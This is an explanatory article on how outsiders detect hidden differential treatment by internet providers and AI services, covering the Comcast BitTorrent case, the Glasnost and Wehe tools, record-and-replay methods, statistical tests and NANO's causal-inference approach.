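# Detecting Hidden Differential Treatment by AI Systems from the Outside

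## Hidden differential treatment and the outside observer

The operator of a network or online service can treat some users or requests differently from otherwise similar ones. An internet provider may slow file sharing but not web pages, and an AI company may answer some customers with a weaker model. Such differential treatment is hidden when the operator does not tell the people it affects. They cannot inspect the operator's equipment, so to find out whether they are getting less than others, they need a black-box test, which relies only on what they send to the system and what it returns. Network researchers have built such tests since about 2007, and researchers have more recently begun to test AI services in similar ways.

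### Comcast and BitTorrent

The best-known early case involved Comcast, then the second-largest internet provider in the United States, and BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer protocol whose users pass pieces of a large file directly to one another instead of fetching the whole file from a central server. Subscribers noticed the problem first. Early in 2007 Robb Topolski, a former software quality engineer at Intel who lived in Oregon, tried to share old barbershop-quartet music over Gnutella, another peer-to-peer network, and could not upload any of it. He recorded the packets, the small units in which data travels over the internet, and compared Comcast connections with connections from other providers. Topolski (2008), in *Network Management and Consumer Expectations*, later told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, that "reset" packets were ending the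 connections whenever the uploading computer was on Comcast's network. Resets are an ordinary part of TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. One computer sends a reset to another to signal that something has gone wrong and the connection should end.

According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008), a Comcast spokesman said in August 2007 that the company was not blocking access to any application and did not "throttle any traffic".

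The Associated Press then ran its own test. It tried to download the King James Bible, chosen for its convenient size and lack of copyright, from two computers on Comcast lines near Philadelphia and San Francisco. Two of three attempts failed, and the third started only after ten minutes. Reporters found no interference on three connections from other companies or on a third Comcast computer, near Boston, though an apparently unrelated error meant they could test the Boston computer only with a different, more widely shared file. The strongest evidence came from recording the San Francisco transfer at both ends. Each computer received resets bearing the other's address, but neither had sent any, so something in between had forged them. Svensson (2007), in *Comcast Blocks Some Internet Traffic*, compared this to a telephone operator who breaks into a call and says goodbye to each party in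 the other's voice.

Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen (2007), of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, repeated the two-ended recording on Comcast accounts in California and Oregon. They ran more than a dozen tests, with several other providers for comparison, and saw forged resets only on incoming connections to Comcast subscribers.

Comcast now admitted that it interfered with peer-to-peer uploads, but said that it did so only during heavy congestion. But Topolski's measurements showed that resets stopped all of his Gnutella uploads and about 40% of his BitTorrent uploads at every hour. In July 2008 Comcast conceded in a letter to the FCC that its system acted regardless of congestion or time of day.

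On 1 August 2008, the FCC voted three to two that the practice was discriminatory and was not reasonable network management. Comcast had already promised to replace it by the end of the year, and the order required it to do so. Within 30 days, Comcast had to tell the FCC what it had been doing, with which equipment and where, file a plan for stopping, and publish the details of the practices that would follow. If Comcast failed to comply, an injunction would take effect automatically.

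The FCC did not fine Comcast, although *Glasnost*, a paper by Dischinger, Marcon and colleagues on a public test for such interference, says it did. In a footnote to the order, the FCC declined "at this time" to assess any forfeiture, its term for a fine, and mentioned concerns about fining Comcast in its first adjudication in this area. Comcast went further than the footnote when it said it was gratified that the Commission had found no conduct "that justified a fine".

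Comcast complied with the order but challenged it, and in April 2010 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, vacated it in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*. The judges ruled only on jurisdiction, because the FCC had not tied its action to any responsibility that Congress had given it by statute. They did not decide whether the interference was reasonable or review the evidence about the resets.

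### Trigger, condition and treatment

The claim that an operator "discriminates" is too vague to test. Dischinger and colleagues sorted internet providers' practices along three dimensions, which translate into three questions that also apply to AI services.

The trigger is the feature of the user or the request that sets off the treatment. For Comcast it was the protocol. For an AI service it can be the type of account. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported that from 8 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its model Claude Fable 5 to accounts that pay per use, so a regular subscription no longer included it.

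An operator may treat users differently only at certain hours, only under heavy load, or only when they have already used the service a lot. Kabel Deutschland, then Germany's biggest cable internet provider, targeted file sharing between 6 pm and midnight. Usage limits are the common AI example, and *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) describes a set of them. A test run at the wrong hour or from a fresh account can miss a policy that is in force.

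The treatment is what the operator does to a request. It can block the request, slow it down or lower the quality of what it returns. Comcast used resets to block connections, and other providers put file-sharing traffic in a slower queue or drop some of its packets. The same trigger can also lead to different treatments depending on how the user connects. Fable 5's filters screened prompts for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, while customers using the programming interface got a refusal.

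Anthropic announced these rules, so the differential treatment was not secret. But disclosure can be partial. Comcast's terms of service mentioned "speed and upstream and downstream rate limitations", but the FCC found that even the best-informed customer could not have inferred from this that Comcast disfavoured peer-to-peer protocols. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it limited Fable 5's help with building frontier language models but did not at first show users when the limits applied, a choice it apologised for and decided to reverse.

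### What can be seen from outside

A tester can choose what to send, when and from which account, and can record what comes back and how long it takes. On a network, the tester can often control both ends of a connection, which is how the reporters showed that neither computer had sent the resets. A user of an AI service controls only one end, so they have no second recording to compare with the answer they receive.

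An outside observer cannot see the operator's rule, the load on its system, or its reasons. Even with forged packets as evidence, Eckersley and colleagues could not work out how Comcast chose which connections to cut. They also saw some large web downloads break off, but not consistently enough to conclude that anyone was interfering. The rule can also change during testing. According to the blog Wetmachine's summary of Topolski's results, interference with Gnutella and the eDonkey file-sharing network stopped on 20 February 2008, while BitTorrent users continued to have trouble.

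A single failed upload or poor answer doesn't prove differential treatment, because services vary widely without any discrimination. Dischinger and colleagues sent two identical flows of data over the same path, back to back, and in one instance found a threefold difference in speed. Garrett, Setenareski and colleagues, in *Monitoring Network Neutrality*, list congestion, other users' traffic and load balancing (spreading traffic over several routes or machines) among the things that testers can mistake for differential treatment. AI models add more variation, since most services generate each answer partly at random. Ready (2026), a software developer, explains in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that when the model gives bad advice, the user can't tell whether it was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden restriction took effect.

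### Some statistical terms

The solution is to repeat the measurement and compare the results with a control. Suppose a subscriber makes ten BitTorrent uploads and ten control uploads that match them in size, route and timing but carry random bytes. Four of the BitTorrent uploads fail, roughly the rate Topolski measured, and none of the controls do.

The *null hypothesis* is the explanation that the tester tries to rule out, here that the provider treats both kinds of upload alike. A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of measurements, here ten results of each kind, could plausibly come from the same distribution. It yields a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If four of the twenty uploads fail and all four are in the BitTorrent group, the p-value is about 0.04, because 210 of the 4,845 arrangements that are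 equally likely under the null hypothesis put all four failures in that group. The p-value is not the probability that the provider is innocent, which also depends on how common such interference was to begin with.

A *false positive* is a test result that indicates differential treatment where there is none. For example, a neighbour's downloads might happen to disrupt a subscriber's BitTorrent uploads but not the controls, leading the subscriber to accuse the provider. Testers often use a p-value threshold of 0.05, which allows a false positive in up to one in twenty tests of an innocent provider. If 10,000 of its customers ran the test, we would expect up to 500 false alarms. A *false negative* is a failure to detect real differential treatment, as when a Kabel Deutschland customer tests at noon, finds nothing and concludes that the provider has no such policy. *Power* is the probability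 that a test detects treatment of a given size. If a provider cuts off 40% of BitTorrent uploads and the controls never fail, a test with ten uploads of each kind will give a p-value below 0.05 about 62% of the time, and a test with twenty of each kind will do so about 95% of the time.

These figures assume that uploads fail independently, which isn't true when a burst of congestion hits several in a row. Repetition does not help against a *confounder*, another cause that varies along with the suspected trigger. If every BitTorrent upload runs in the evening and every control in the morning, evening congestion can produce the whole difference, and more uploads will only make the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

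### Difference, cause and intent

Even a sound comparison shows only that the treatment differs. It does not show that the operator caused the difference or intended it, which are two separate claims, and capable researchers got both wrong in 2008.

A group at the University of Colorado announced that Comcast had begun to disrupt connections of every kind, including web browsing and e-mail, in a notice circulated in Infowarrior's *Comcast using new disruptive traffic-shaping*. Like the earlier testers, the group had recorded forged resets. Its retraction, circulated in NNSquad's *Univ. of Colorado says their earlier test results were in error*, traced them to the group's own network address translator, a device that lets several computers share one internet address. The test had opened more connections than the device could track, and the device, not Comcast, had produced the resets.

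Vuze, an online video company, ranked internet providers by how often its users' connections received resets. AT&T denied inserting any and called the measurements misleading, according to Benton's *AT&T to Vuze*. Vuze accepted the denial and described its data as "credible and transparent, but not conclusive", according to MediaPost's *AT&T Denies Vuze Report To FCC*. Resets also occur for legitimate reasons, and counting them does not show who sent them.

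The case against Comcast was better because it addressed cause directly. Recordings from both ends ruled out the two computers as the source of the interference, and tests on other providers' lines made it unlikely that a third network was responsible. Topolski also estimated where the interference took place, using a counter in every packet that falls by one at each router. In eighteen interrupted tests, the counter showed that the packet had passed four routers and was on its way out of Comcast's network.

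Intent is harder to establish from outside. In April 2008 Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, experienced a Comcast outage in which ordinary TCP connections failed but simple diagnostic messages still got through. He guessed that equipment for restricting peer-to-peer traffic had broken down, but withdrew the guess in *Comcast Outage* (2008) after corresponding with the company's engineers. An external routing event had pushed a handful of core routers past a memory limit, and they had switched to a mode in which an internal security policy allowed the diagnostics but blocked TCP. Comcast's own equipment did treat the two kinds of traffic differently, but the company had apparently never meant that policy for its subscribers' traffic. Bellovin could not have learned this from measurements on his own connection.

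Proof of intent usually has to come from the operator, in an admission or a document, as it did in Comcast's letter of July 2008. Outside tests can still undermine a stated purpose. When Eckersley and colleagues offered a file of only 500 kilobytes from a line that had been idle for a day, the resets came just as they did after the line had uploaded some 500 megabytes. This result is hard to reconcile with a measure against heavy users, but it does not establish Comcast's real purpose. The FCC pointed out that peer-to-peer video competed with Comcast's own video-on-demand service, but a motive is not proof either. The FCC did not need to determine Comcast's intent, because it held that the practice blocked content in some circumstances whatever Comcast had intended. It then asked how well the practice fitted the goal of easing congestion. The fit was poor because the resets hit people who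 used little bandwidth, at hours when the network was quiet, and spared heavy users of other programs at the busiest times.

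## Paired test flows in Glasnost and Wehe

The evidence against Comcast came from people who could record and interpret packets, which most subscribers can't do. In March 2008 Dischinger and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and Microsoft Research, opened their Glasnost test to anyone with a web browser. The user picked an application, clicked a button and learned a few minutes later whether something on the line was treating that application's traffic differently. An earlier attempt, which required administrator rights and an open port in the user's firewall, had attracted fewer than fifty people.

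Glasnost and Wehe, a later phone app, both send a probe that looks like the traffic suspected of being slowed and a control that does not, then compare their speeds. The tester has to tell a deliberate slowdown from an ordinary one and make sure that the provider's equipment recognises the probe but not the control.

### Two flows that differ in one respect

A small program in the browser exchanged data with a Glasnost server in flows, each a series of packets over one connection. In the BitTorrent flow, the two computers imitated a BitTorrent session. Each sent the other a 68-byte greeting and a 166-byte list of the pieces of the file it held. Three short messages followed, then a 256-kilobyte piece of the file. In the control flow, they exchanged messages of the same sizes in the same order, but filled them with random bytes. A provider that slows BitTorrent traffic by reading the contents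 of packets to recognise it (deep packet inspection) would slow the BitTorrent flow but not the control flow.

Providers can also identify traffic by its port, a number in each packet that the receiving computer uses to deliver it to the right program. To test for this, Glasnost sent BitTorrent content to port 6881, which BitTorrent often uses, and to port 10009, which belongs to no particular application. Glasnost ran both the content test and the port test for uploads and for downloads, making four tests in all.

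Both flows ran between the same two computers over the same path, so differences in software, distance or packet size could not explain a gap between them. Other traffic on the path still could, because it changes from moment to moment. To account for this, Dischinger and colleagues ran the flows one after another and repeated them. They found that running both at once made the flows compete with each other and worsened the results.

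### How Glasnost handled noise

To learn how much speeds ordinarily vary, the researchers measured 3,705 home broadband connections over a month. On each connection, they ran five BitTorrent flows interspersed with five control flows, each lasting 60 seconds. They assumed that competing traffic can lower a flow's throughput, the amount of data delivered per second, but never raise it. If most of the five runs of either type come close to the fastest, there was probably little competing traffic, and the fastest run is a good estimate of the throughput the line can deliver.

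Glasnost discarded a test if the median throughput fell more than 20% below the maximum. Suppose five uploads reach 980, 960, 950, 700 and 400 kilobits per second. The median is 950, only 3% below the maximum, so Glasnost keeps the test despite the two slow uploads. If the speeds are 980, 600, 580, 560 and 550, the median is 41% below the maximum and Glasnost discards the test without a verdict. In the sample, 85.2% of upload tests and 75.7% of download tests met the 20% limit. However, a provider whose interference makes speeds erratic could cause Glasnost to discard the tests that would have exposed the interference.

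For the remaining tests, Glasnost compared the highest throughput of the BitTorrent flows with that of the controls, and reported differential treatment if the two differed by more than a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches milder slowdowns but produces more false positives. To choose it, Dischinger and colleagues took 302 test runs from customers of providers that they knew did not differentiate, so any positive result was false. The false positive rate fell steeply to 0.58% as they raised the threshold to 20%, but reached zero only at 40%. They chose 20% and accepted that Glasnost would miss smaller slowdowns.

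The 0.58% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it reflects only about two false alarms in 302 runs. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1% to 2.4%.

### The six-minute version

The full test took 10 minutes for one trigger, either content or port, and 20 minutes for both. Nearly half the users gave up within 10 minutes, and only 40% stayed to the end. The researchers therefore cut each flow to 20 seconds and ran each type twice instead of five times. All four tests then took 16 flows, or 5 minutes and 20 seconds, and more than 80% of users finished.

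Two runs are too few to say much about noise. To estimate the damage, the researchers took long tests that had given a clear verdict, deleted everything that the short version would not have recorded, and analysed what remained. The short version rejected nearly a quarter of these tests as too noisy. For the others, its errors depended on the threshold:

| Version | Threshold | False positives | False negatives | Compared with |
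|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long test | 20% | 0.58% | none given | providers known not to differentiate |
| Short test | 20% | 2.8% | 0.9% | verdict of the long test |
| Short test | 50% | 0.7% | 1.7% | verdict of the long test |

Raising the threshold to 50% brought false positives back to about the level of the long test, and Dischinger and colleagues considered the extra false negatives acceptable. But the false negative rates include only cases that the long test detected. Both versions miss a provider that slows BitTorrent by 15%, so the table doesn't count it. With the 50% threshold, the test will usually also miss a provider that cuts speeds by a third.

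### What Glasnost found

Between 18 March 2008 and 21 September 2009, 368,815 users of 5,846 providers ran Glasnost. Each internet address counts as one user, so someone whose address changed may appear more than once. About 10% of users got a positive result in at least one of the four BitTorrent tests, and this share hardly changed after the first few weeks.

False alarms cannot account for all of the 10%. If the 0.7% rate applies separately to each of the four tests, at most 2.8% of unaffected users would see a false alarm in at least one, though that would still be thousands of people. The 10% figure is weak evidence about internet users in general, because people who suspected their provider were more likely to take the test. Dischinger and colleagues made no claim about people who didn't take it.

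The results also showed how providers treated BitTorrent. For January and February 2009, the researchers ranked the providers with at least 100 tests by the share of users affected. More than half of the top 30 slowed only uploads, and most recognised BitTorrent by both content and port. At the median provider in this group, only 21% of users tested positive, and the test's errors were far too rare to explain the negative results. Some providers may have targeted only heavy users or installed the equipment in only part of the network. Others differentiated only at busy times. Of 30 providers with enough tests in both the evening and the early morning, slightly more than half differentiated in both periods and the rest only in the evening. A customer therefore can't rely on a verdict about the provider as a whole.

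More than a hundred users wrote to the researchers. About 6% of these users doubted a negative result, sometimes because their provider had published a policy of slowing BitTorrent. Nobody complained of a false positive, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since users who already suspect their provider have little reason to question a positive result.

### Other tools, other measurements

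Differential treatment can also show up as packet loss or delay. NetPolice compared different applications' packet loss rates in backbone networks, the long-distance carriers that connect providers. DiffProbe compared the delay and packet loss of Skype or Vonage calls with those of a control flow, and could detect small increases in delay that Glasnost would miss. ShaperProbe looked for a sudden, lasting change in the rate at which data arrived, which can reveal a limit on a subscriber's whole connection but not which application, if any, triggered it.

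### Whether the classifier recognises the probe

Providers usually buy traffic shapers, the equipment that slows traffic, from specialist firms. A shaper's classifier decides which application each flow belongs to, using rules that are normally secret. If the classifier doesn't recognize Glasnost's imitation of BitTorrent as BitTorrent, the shaper won't slow it and the user will get a false negative. Repeating the test can't correct this, because the classifier will make the same mistake every time.

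Dischinger and colleagues had a rare chance to check because one vendor, Ipoque, had published its classification code under pressure from privacy groups. They had built a tool that turned a recording of an application's traffic into a new Glasnost test, and they used it to imitate ten kinds of traffic, including BitTorrent, YouTube, World of Warcraft and ordinary web browsing. Ipoque's code classified every imitation as the real application. The check covered only unencrypted traffic, and the researchers made no claim about encrypted applications.

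They then tried the tests on a customer line of Kabel Deutschland, the provider that slowed file sharing in the evening. Glasnost detected the slowdown for the file-sharing networks BitTorrent, Gnutella and eMule, but not for web, e-mail or remote-login traffic on their normal ports. When the researchers sent that same web, e-mail and remote-login traffic through ports that file-sharing programs use, it slowed too. Kabel Deutschland's published policy did not mention this side effect, so either the company had left it out or the equipment was misconfigured.

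### Record and replay

By the mid-2010s, video had replaced file sharing as the main target, and people increasingly used the internet on phones. Researchers could no longer write out a protocol by hand for each suspect application. In *Identifying Traffic Differentiation in Mobile Networks*, Molavi Kakhki, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2015) found that one commercial shaper listed more than 700 applications and another about 2,000 filters, with updates every few months or more often. Glasnost had a tool for turning recordings into tests, but they could not get it to work, even with help from a member of the Glasnost team.

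Their alternative, record and replay, starts with a person using an app such as YouTube while a server on the route records every packet. Software then turns the recording into two scripts, one for the user's phone and one for a replay server that the researchers control. The scripts preserve the contents, order and timing of the messages. Over TCP, each side waits to send a message until it has received everything the other side had sent before it in the recording, and it sends no byte earlier than in the original. The replay therefore runs at the app's pace instead of using the line's full capacity, as Glasnost's flows did.

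The researchers placed the shapers between a phone and a replay server and changed the traffic piece by piece to find out which features the classifiers matched. One of the devices recognised unencrypted YouTube traffic from the first packet alone. That packet had to begin with the web command "GET" and contain the word "youtube". Adding a single byte at the front stopped the device from recognising YouTube, while changing later packets had no effect. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) also reports that the rules are often simple and match only certain keywords in web traffic. A faithful replay is therefore likely to work, because it contains the same keywords as the original, but a small error in the part the classifier checks can spoil the test.

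### A control can have a trigger of its own

The same experiments exposed a fault in the kind of control that Glasnost had used, which assumes that random bytes won't be classified as any particular application. When Molavi Kakhki and colleagues sent random contents to random high-numbered ports, a shaper labelled the traffic as peer-to-peer. In one experiment they set the device to limit YouTube to 1 megabit per second and peer-to-peer traffic to 512 kilobits. The YouTube replay ran at 1 megabit, while the randomised version, which should not have been limited, ran at half that speed. A tester comparing the two would have concluded that the network favoured YouTube.

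The researchers switched to a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that hides the traffic's contents from the shaper. They put the tunnel's far end on the same machine as the replay server, so routing traffic through it added less than two milliseconds of delay. Encryption lowered throughput by about 2% or less for YouTube, Netflix and Google Hangouts, but by more than 15% for Skype, whose packets are small.

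A tunnel does not guarantee fair treatment either. On H2O, an American mobile network, replays with random contents ran faster than the plain replays and those inside the tunnel. H2O apparently gave ordinary web traffic better service than video or VPN connections. If a provider slows the probe and the control equally, their speeds match and the test detects no difference. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues noticed the problem only because they had a third kind of traffic to compare.

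### What counts as a slowdown

With their own shaper, the researchers knew when it was limiting traffic and could compare statistical methods against the truth. They tried Glasnost's comparison of maximum speeds, NetPolice's method and a new one of their own, the area test. NetPolice used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions of measurements instead of single numbers. For any speed, one can ask what share of the measurements in each set is at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any speed:

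D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares at or below speed x.

D ignores how far apart the speeds are. If every control measurement is 1% faster than every measurement of the app, D reaches its maximum of 1, though no user would notice the difference. The area test therefore also measures the area between the curves F₁ and F₂, divides it by the lower of the two peak speeds, and requires the result to exceed a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2.

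The researchers set the shaper's limit below the app's average speed, between its average and its peak, and above its peak. For YouTube, Netflix, Skype and Hangouts, with no added packet loss, the methods reported differential treatment in these shares of tests:

| Method | Limit below the app's average | Limit between average and peak | Limit above the app's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasnost | 90–100% | 92–100% | 100% |
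| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 100% | 40–67% | 0% |
| Area test | 100% | 0–28% | 0% |

Molavi Kakhki and colleagues counted Glasnost's reports in the last column as errors, because a limit that an app never reaches does it no harm. The shaper did single out the app's traffic, though, and Glasnost hit the limit because it sent data faster than the app would have. Whether such a report is a false positive depends on what the tester wants to know. A regulator looking for discriminatory rules would want to know about the limit, while a customer who only wants smooth video would not. Replays at the app's own pace show whether the limit affects the app, but they cannot reveal a limit higher than the speed of the recording.

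Packet loss made detection harder. It affected the area test less than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for Skype, but every method became inaccurate once correlated losses exceeded about 1.5%.

### Wehe's test for one user

Wehe brought record and replay to many users. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) describes the version used to collect about a million tests. It came with the team's own recordings of traffic from YouTube, Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, NBC Sports, Vimeo, Spotify and Skype, so users did not have to record theirs.

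The control is a copy of the recording with every bit inverted. Inversion destroys keywords such as "youtube" but keeps the size and timing of every packet, and there is no tunnel to slow the traffic. Random bytes would also destroy the keywords, but the team had found in earlier work that they triggered differential treatment in ways that inverted bits did not. Wehe's *Technical details* is out of date and still describes the control as "random strings".

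When a user selects an app, Wehe runs the original replay and the inverted one back to back. It divides the length of the recording into 100 intervals and measures the throughput in each. On a slow line the replay takes longer and yields more measurements. Wehe reports a difference for this pair only if it passes three checks, which M-Lab's *Wehe*, a page by the organisation that hosts many of the test servers, sets out with the formulas:

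- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value below 0.05. With 100 measurements in each replay, this requires a D of about 0.19.
- The result survives resampling. Wehe repeats the test on random subsets of the measurements, and the subsets must agree with the full test at least 95% of the time. NetPolice, from which Wehe took the idea, used random halves.
- The average speeds differ by at least 10%. Wehe subtracts the original's average from the control's and divides by the larger of the two.

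If the control averages 10 megabits per second and YouTube averages 1.5, the difference is 85%. If YouTube averages 9.5, the difference is 5% and Wehe reports nothing, however small the p-value. The 10% minimum largely duplicates the area test, because when one curve lies entirely to one side of the other, the area between them equals the difference between the averages. M-Lab's formula gives a negative difference when the app runs faster than the control, so Wehe does not report an app that gets better treatment.

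Consecutive speed measurements on a phone, like uploads during a burst of congestion, are not independent, so the p-value can be too low. Resampling does not fix this, because random subsets of a replay will include measurements from the same period of weak signal. Only another replay at a different time can show whether the slowdown is due to the app or the signal.

Wehe runs a second pair of tests only when the first indicates a difference, and it tells the user about the difference only if both pairs show it. Three pairs had given low error rates in earlier work, but testing every app took 16 minutes, and users complained. The shorter procedure favours the provider because both pairs must show a difference. Suppose that each pair has a 5% false positive rate and detects a given slowdown 90% of the time. If the pairs err independently, requiring two positives reduces the false positive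 rate to 0.25% but also lowers the detection rate to 81%. In practice, a bad signal can last through both pairs, so the actual false positive rate will be higher. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using only one or two pairs may increase errors in individual users' results. For their own conclusions, they pooled results from many users of the same provider.

Two precautions deal with less obvious confounders. The team ran the original and inverted replays in random order, in case the first affected how the network treated the second, and found no sign that it did. Wehe also measures speeds both on the phone and on the server. Many mobile networks place a proxy between the two that receives data from the server at full speed and passes it on slowly, so measurements on the server alone would miss the slowdown.

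Wehe's replays come from its own servers and not from Netflix or YouTube, so the test cannot detect a rule based on a service's internet addresses, or congestion on the link to the service's network. The recordings also go out of date. In January 2019 Amazon Prime Video changed from encrypted to unencrypted delivery, and the team had to make a new recording. Until a recording is updated, a provider can slow the real service without slowing the old replay.

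### The 2021 criticism of Wehe

The most serious challenge to Wehe concerns encrypted video. Khandkar and Hanawal (2021), in *Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection*, put a commercial shaper between a client and a replay server and observed how it labelled the traffic. The shaper identified YouTube when they opened it in a browser, but labelled replayed YouTube traffic only as generic encrypted web traffic. If a provider had used this device to slow YouTube, the replay would not have been slowed, and Wehe would have told the user that it found no throttling.

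Their explanation concerns the Server Name Indication (SNI), the name of the requested site, which a browser normally sends in plain text before an encrypted connection begins. Shapers rely heavily on this name because they can't read the encrypted traffic that follows. Khandkar and Hanawal argued that Wehe's replays did not present the SNI properly. They also reported that Wehe sent encrypted recordings through port 80, the port for unencrypted web traffic, where a classifier might not look for an encrypted connection. When they added YouTube's SNI to their replay and used port 443, the normal port for encrypted traffic, the shaper labelled the replay as YouTube.

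The experiment shows what happens when the server name is missing from a replay, but not that it is missing from Wehe's replays. Khandkar and Hanawal needed detailed logs and parallel replays, which the app does not offer, so they wrote a client and server to imitate it and did not run the app's own traffic through the shaper. Li and colleagues had written that for encrypted services Wehe replays exactly the bytes it recorded, and a complete recording includes the opening message, which contains the name. Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), who include two of Wehe's developers, state in *Localizing Traffic Differentiation* that the original traces preserve the SNI. If so, the imitation probably left out the name that the real replay contains.

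Tests on real networks also provide direct evidence that the replays work. Li and colleagues bought prepaid SIM cards from AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon, ran each replay ten times, and found that replays of particular video services ran slower than their inverted controls. The carriers' classifiers would have had no basis for slowing these replays without recognising them. The team also streamed from the real Netflix and YouTube apps on these carriers. With one unexplained exception, Netflix on Sprint, the apps chose a higher resolution when a VPN hid their traffic, so the carriers were slowing the real services as well.

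But these successes provide little evidence about networks where Wehe detects no differential treatment. A classifier that uses the port could still miss a replay on port 80, and the statement about the SNI does not address this possibility. A positive result from Wehe is therefore much more informative to a user than a negative one.

Khandkar and Hanawal also doubted the control. They ran two original replays and one inverted replay at the same time while other video services used the connection. The two originals kept similar speeds, but the inverted replay's speed diverged from theirs, which suggested that the network put it in a different class. This result does not apply directly to Wehe, which runs its replays one after another on a phone that is ideally doing nothing else. But it is consistent with the earlier problem with random bytes, since in both cases the network may classify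 traffic that resembles no known service and set its speed accordingly.

In *FairNet* (2021), the same two researchers dropped artificial controls. Their app imitates downloads from two similar services at once, such as YouTube and Netflix, each with its correct SNI, and compares their speeds. The classifier can therefore recognize both flows. A provider that holds all video to the same low speed would pass this test, because YouTube and Netflix would slow down together, but Wehe's inverted control could detect the throttling.

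Encryption may eventually hide the SNI too. Li and colleagues expect that shapers would then recognise services by the size and timing of their packets, and they believe Wehe would still work because its replays preserve these patterns. But the inverted control also preserves them, so a shaper that used them would slow both replays and Wehe would detect no difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that detecting such a rule would take a second control whose packets do not follow any app's pattern.

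## Inferring discrimination from ordinary traffic

Glasnost and Wehe exchange traffic with the testers' own servers, so neither can detect a provider that picks out a service by its internet address and slows it. NANO, the Network Access Neutrality Observatory, instead recorded how people's ordinary traffic performed and compared customers of different providers. Tariq, Motiwala and Feamster (2008) first tried the idea in simulation in *NANO*, and hoped it would also clear providers that did nothing wrong. Tariq, Motiwala and colleagues (2009) built the system and tried it on a research network in *Detecting network neutrality violations with causal inference*.

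Each volunteer installed a program that watched the packets entering and leaving their computer. It recorded throughput, delay and signs of lost packets for each connection, along with the operating system and the load on the processor and memory. The volunteer typed in their provider, type of contract, location and kind of internet connection. The program regularly sent summaries to a central server, which made the comparisons.

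### The same user with another provider

Suppose a customer gets 5 megabits per second from a video site. To blame the provider, we would need to know what speed the same customer would have had at that moment through a different provider. Tariq (2010), in *Modeling Performance of Internet-Based Services Using Causal Reasoning*, writes G₁ for the performance of a service through the provider under test and G₀ for its performance without that provider. The provider's causal effect is the difference between their averages:

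θ = E(G₁) − E(G₀).

Nobody can observe both values for one download. The records contain only the performance Y that each user got and whether they used this provider (X = 1) or another (X = 0). Researchers can use these records to calculate the association, E(Y | X = 1) − E(Y | X = 0). If users were assigned to providers at random, the association would be an unbiased estimate of θ. But people choose their providers, and researchers can't make them switch.

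NANO therefore tried to compare only users in similar circumstances. Tariq listed three groups of confounders:

- Client: the browser, operating system, computer, home network and service contract. Browsers open different numbers of connections at once, for example, so a provider whose customers favour one browser may look faster or slower because of it.
- Network: the location of the user and the server, and the quality of the path between them.
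- Time: mainly the hour of the day.

NANO was designed not to adjust for congestion, so that it could test whether congestion was specific to one provider. Because of this, and because it compares providers rather than services, NANO cannot distinguish a provider that slows a video site from one whose whole network is overloaded. An overloaded provider could therefore test positive without treating any traffic differently. Adjusting for too much is also a risk, because if a provider deliberately neglects its link to a service, adjusting for the quality of the path will hide the neglect.

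### Stratification

NANO sorted the measurements into *strata*, groups in which every confounder has nearly the same value. One stratum might hold downloads by users of one browser version, in one city, between 8 and 9 pm. Within each stratum s, it subtracted the baseline from the provider's average:

θ(s) = E(Y | X = 1, s) − E(Y | X = 0, s).

The baseline was the average of the other providers with users in that stratum. NANO then took the plain average of θ(s) over all n strata:

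θ̂ = (1/n) Σ θ(s).

The following invented figures, in megabits per second, show why this matters. The only confounder is the distance to the server.

| | Speed near the server | Speed far from it | Share of users near | Average of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other providers | 10 | 4 | 50% | 7.0 |
| Provider A | 10 | 4 | 20% | 5.2 |
| Provider B | 8 | 3.2 | 90% | 7.5 |

Provider A looks 1.8 megabits slower than the others because more of its customers live far from the server. Within each stratum, its customers get the same speed as everyone else, so the estimated effect is zero. Provider B slows the service by 20%, but its overall average is the highest because most of its customers live nearby. Its estimated effects within the two strata are −2 and −0.8 megabits, which average −1.4.

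The plain average counts both strata equally, although 90% of B's customers are in the first. B's customers lose about 1.9 megabits on average. Tariq knew that strata differ in size, but the standard epidemiological methods for combining them work only for yes-or-no outcomes.

If most providers slow the same service, slow service becomes the baseline and NANO will not detect the discrimination. Tariq suggested comparing with the best provider instead, or with a laboratory model of the service.

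### Tests on five artificial providers

Tariq created five providers on Emulab, a testbed for network experiments. Their clients downloaded files from PlanetLab, a worldwide set of research computers. Three providers were neutral, while the other two, D1 and D2, dropped 0.1% and 0.3% of the packets they targeted. He also made location a confounder by having D1's and D2's clients in the web experiments use nearby servers for 60% and 90% of their downloads, compared with 10% to 70% for the neutral providers. As a result, D1 and D2 looked about as fast overall as the neutral providers, or faster.

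NANO estimated these effects on throughput, in kilobits per second, with 90% confidence intervals for D1 and D2:

| Traffic slowed | Neutral providers | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web downloads, by D1 and D2 | +2 to +15 | −109 ± 39 | −425 ± 72 |
| Long downloads from service 1, by D1 | +5 to +19 | −61 ± 21 | +5 ± 16 |
| Long downloads from service 2, by D2 | +2 to +6 | +4 ± 18 | −401 ± 67 |
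| BitTorrent with certain peers, by D2 | +12 to +21 | not tested | −306 ± 121 |

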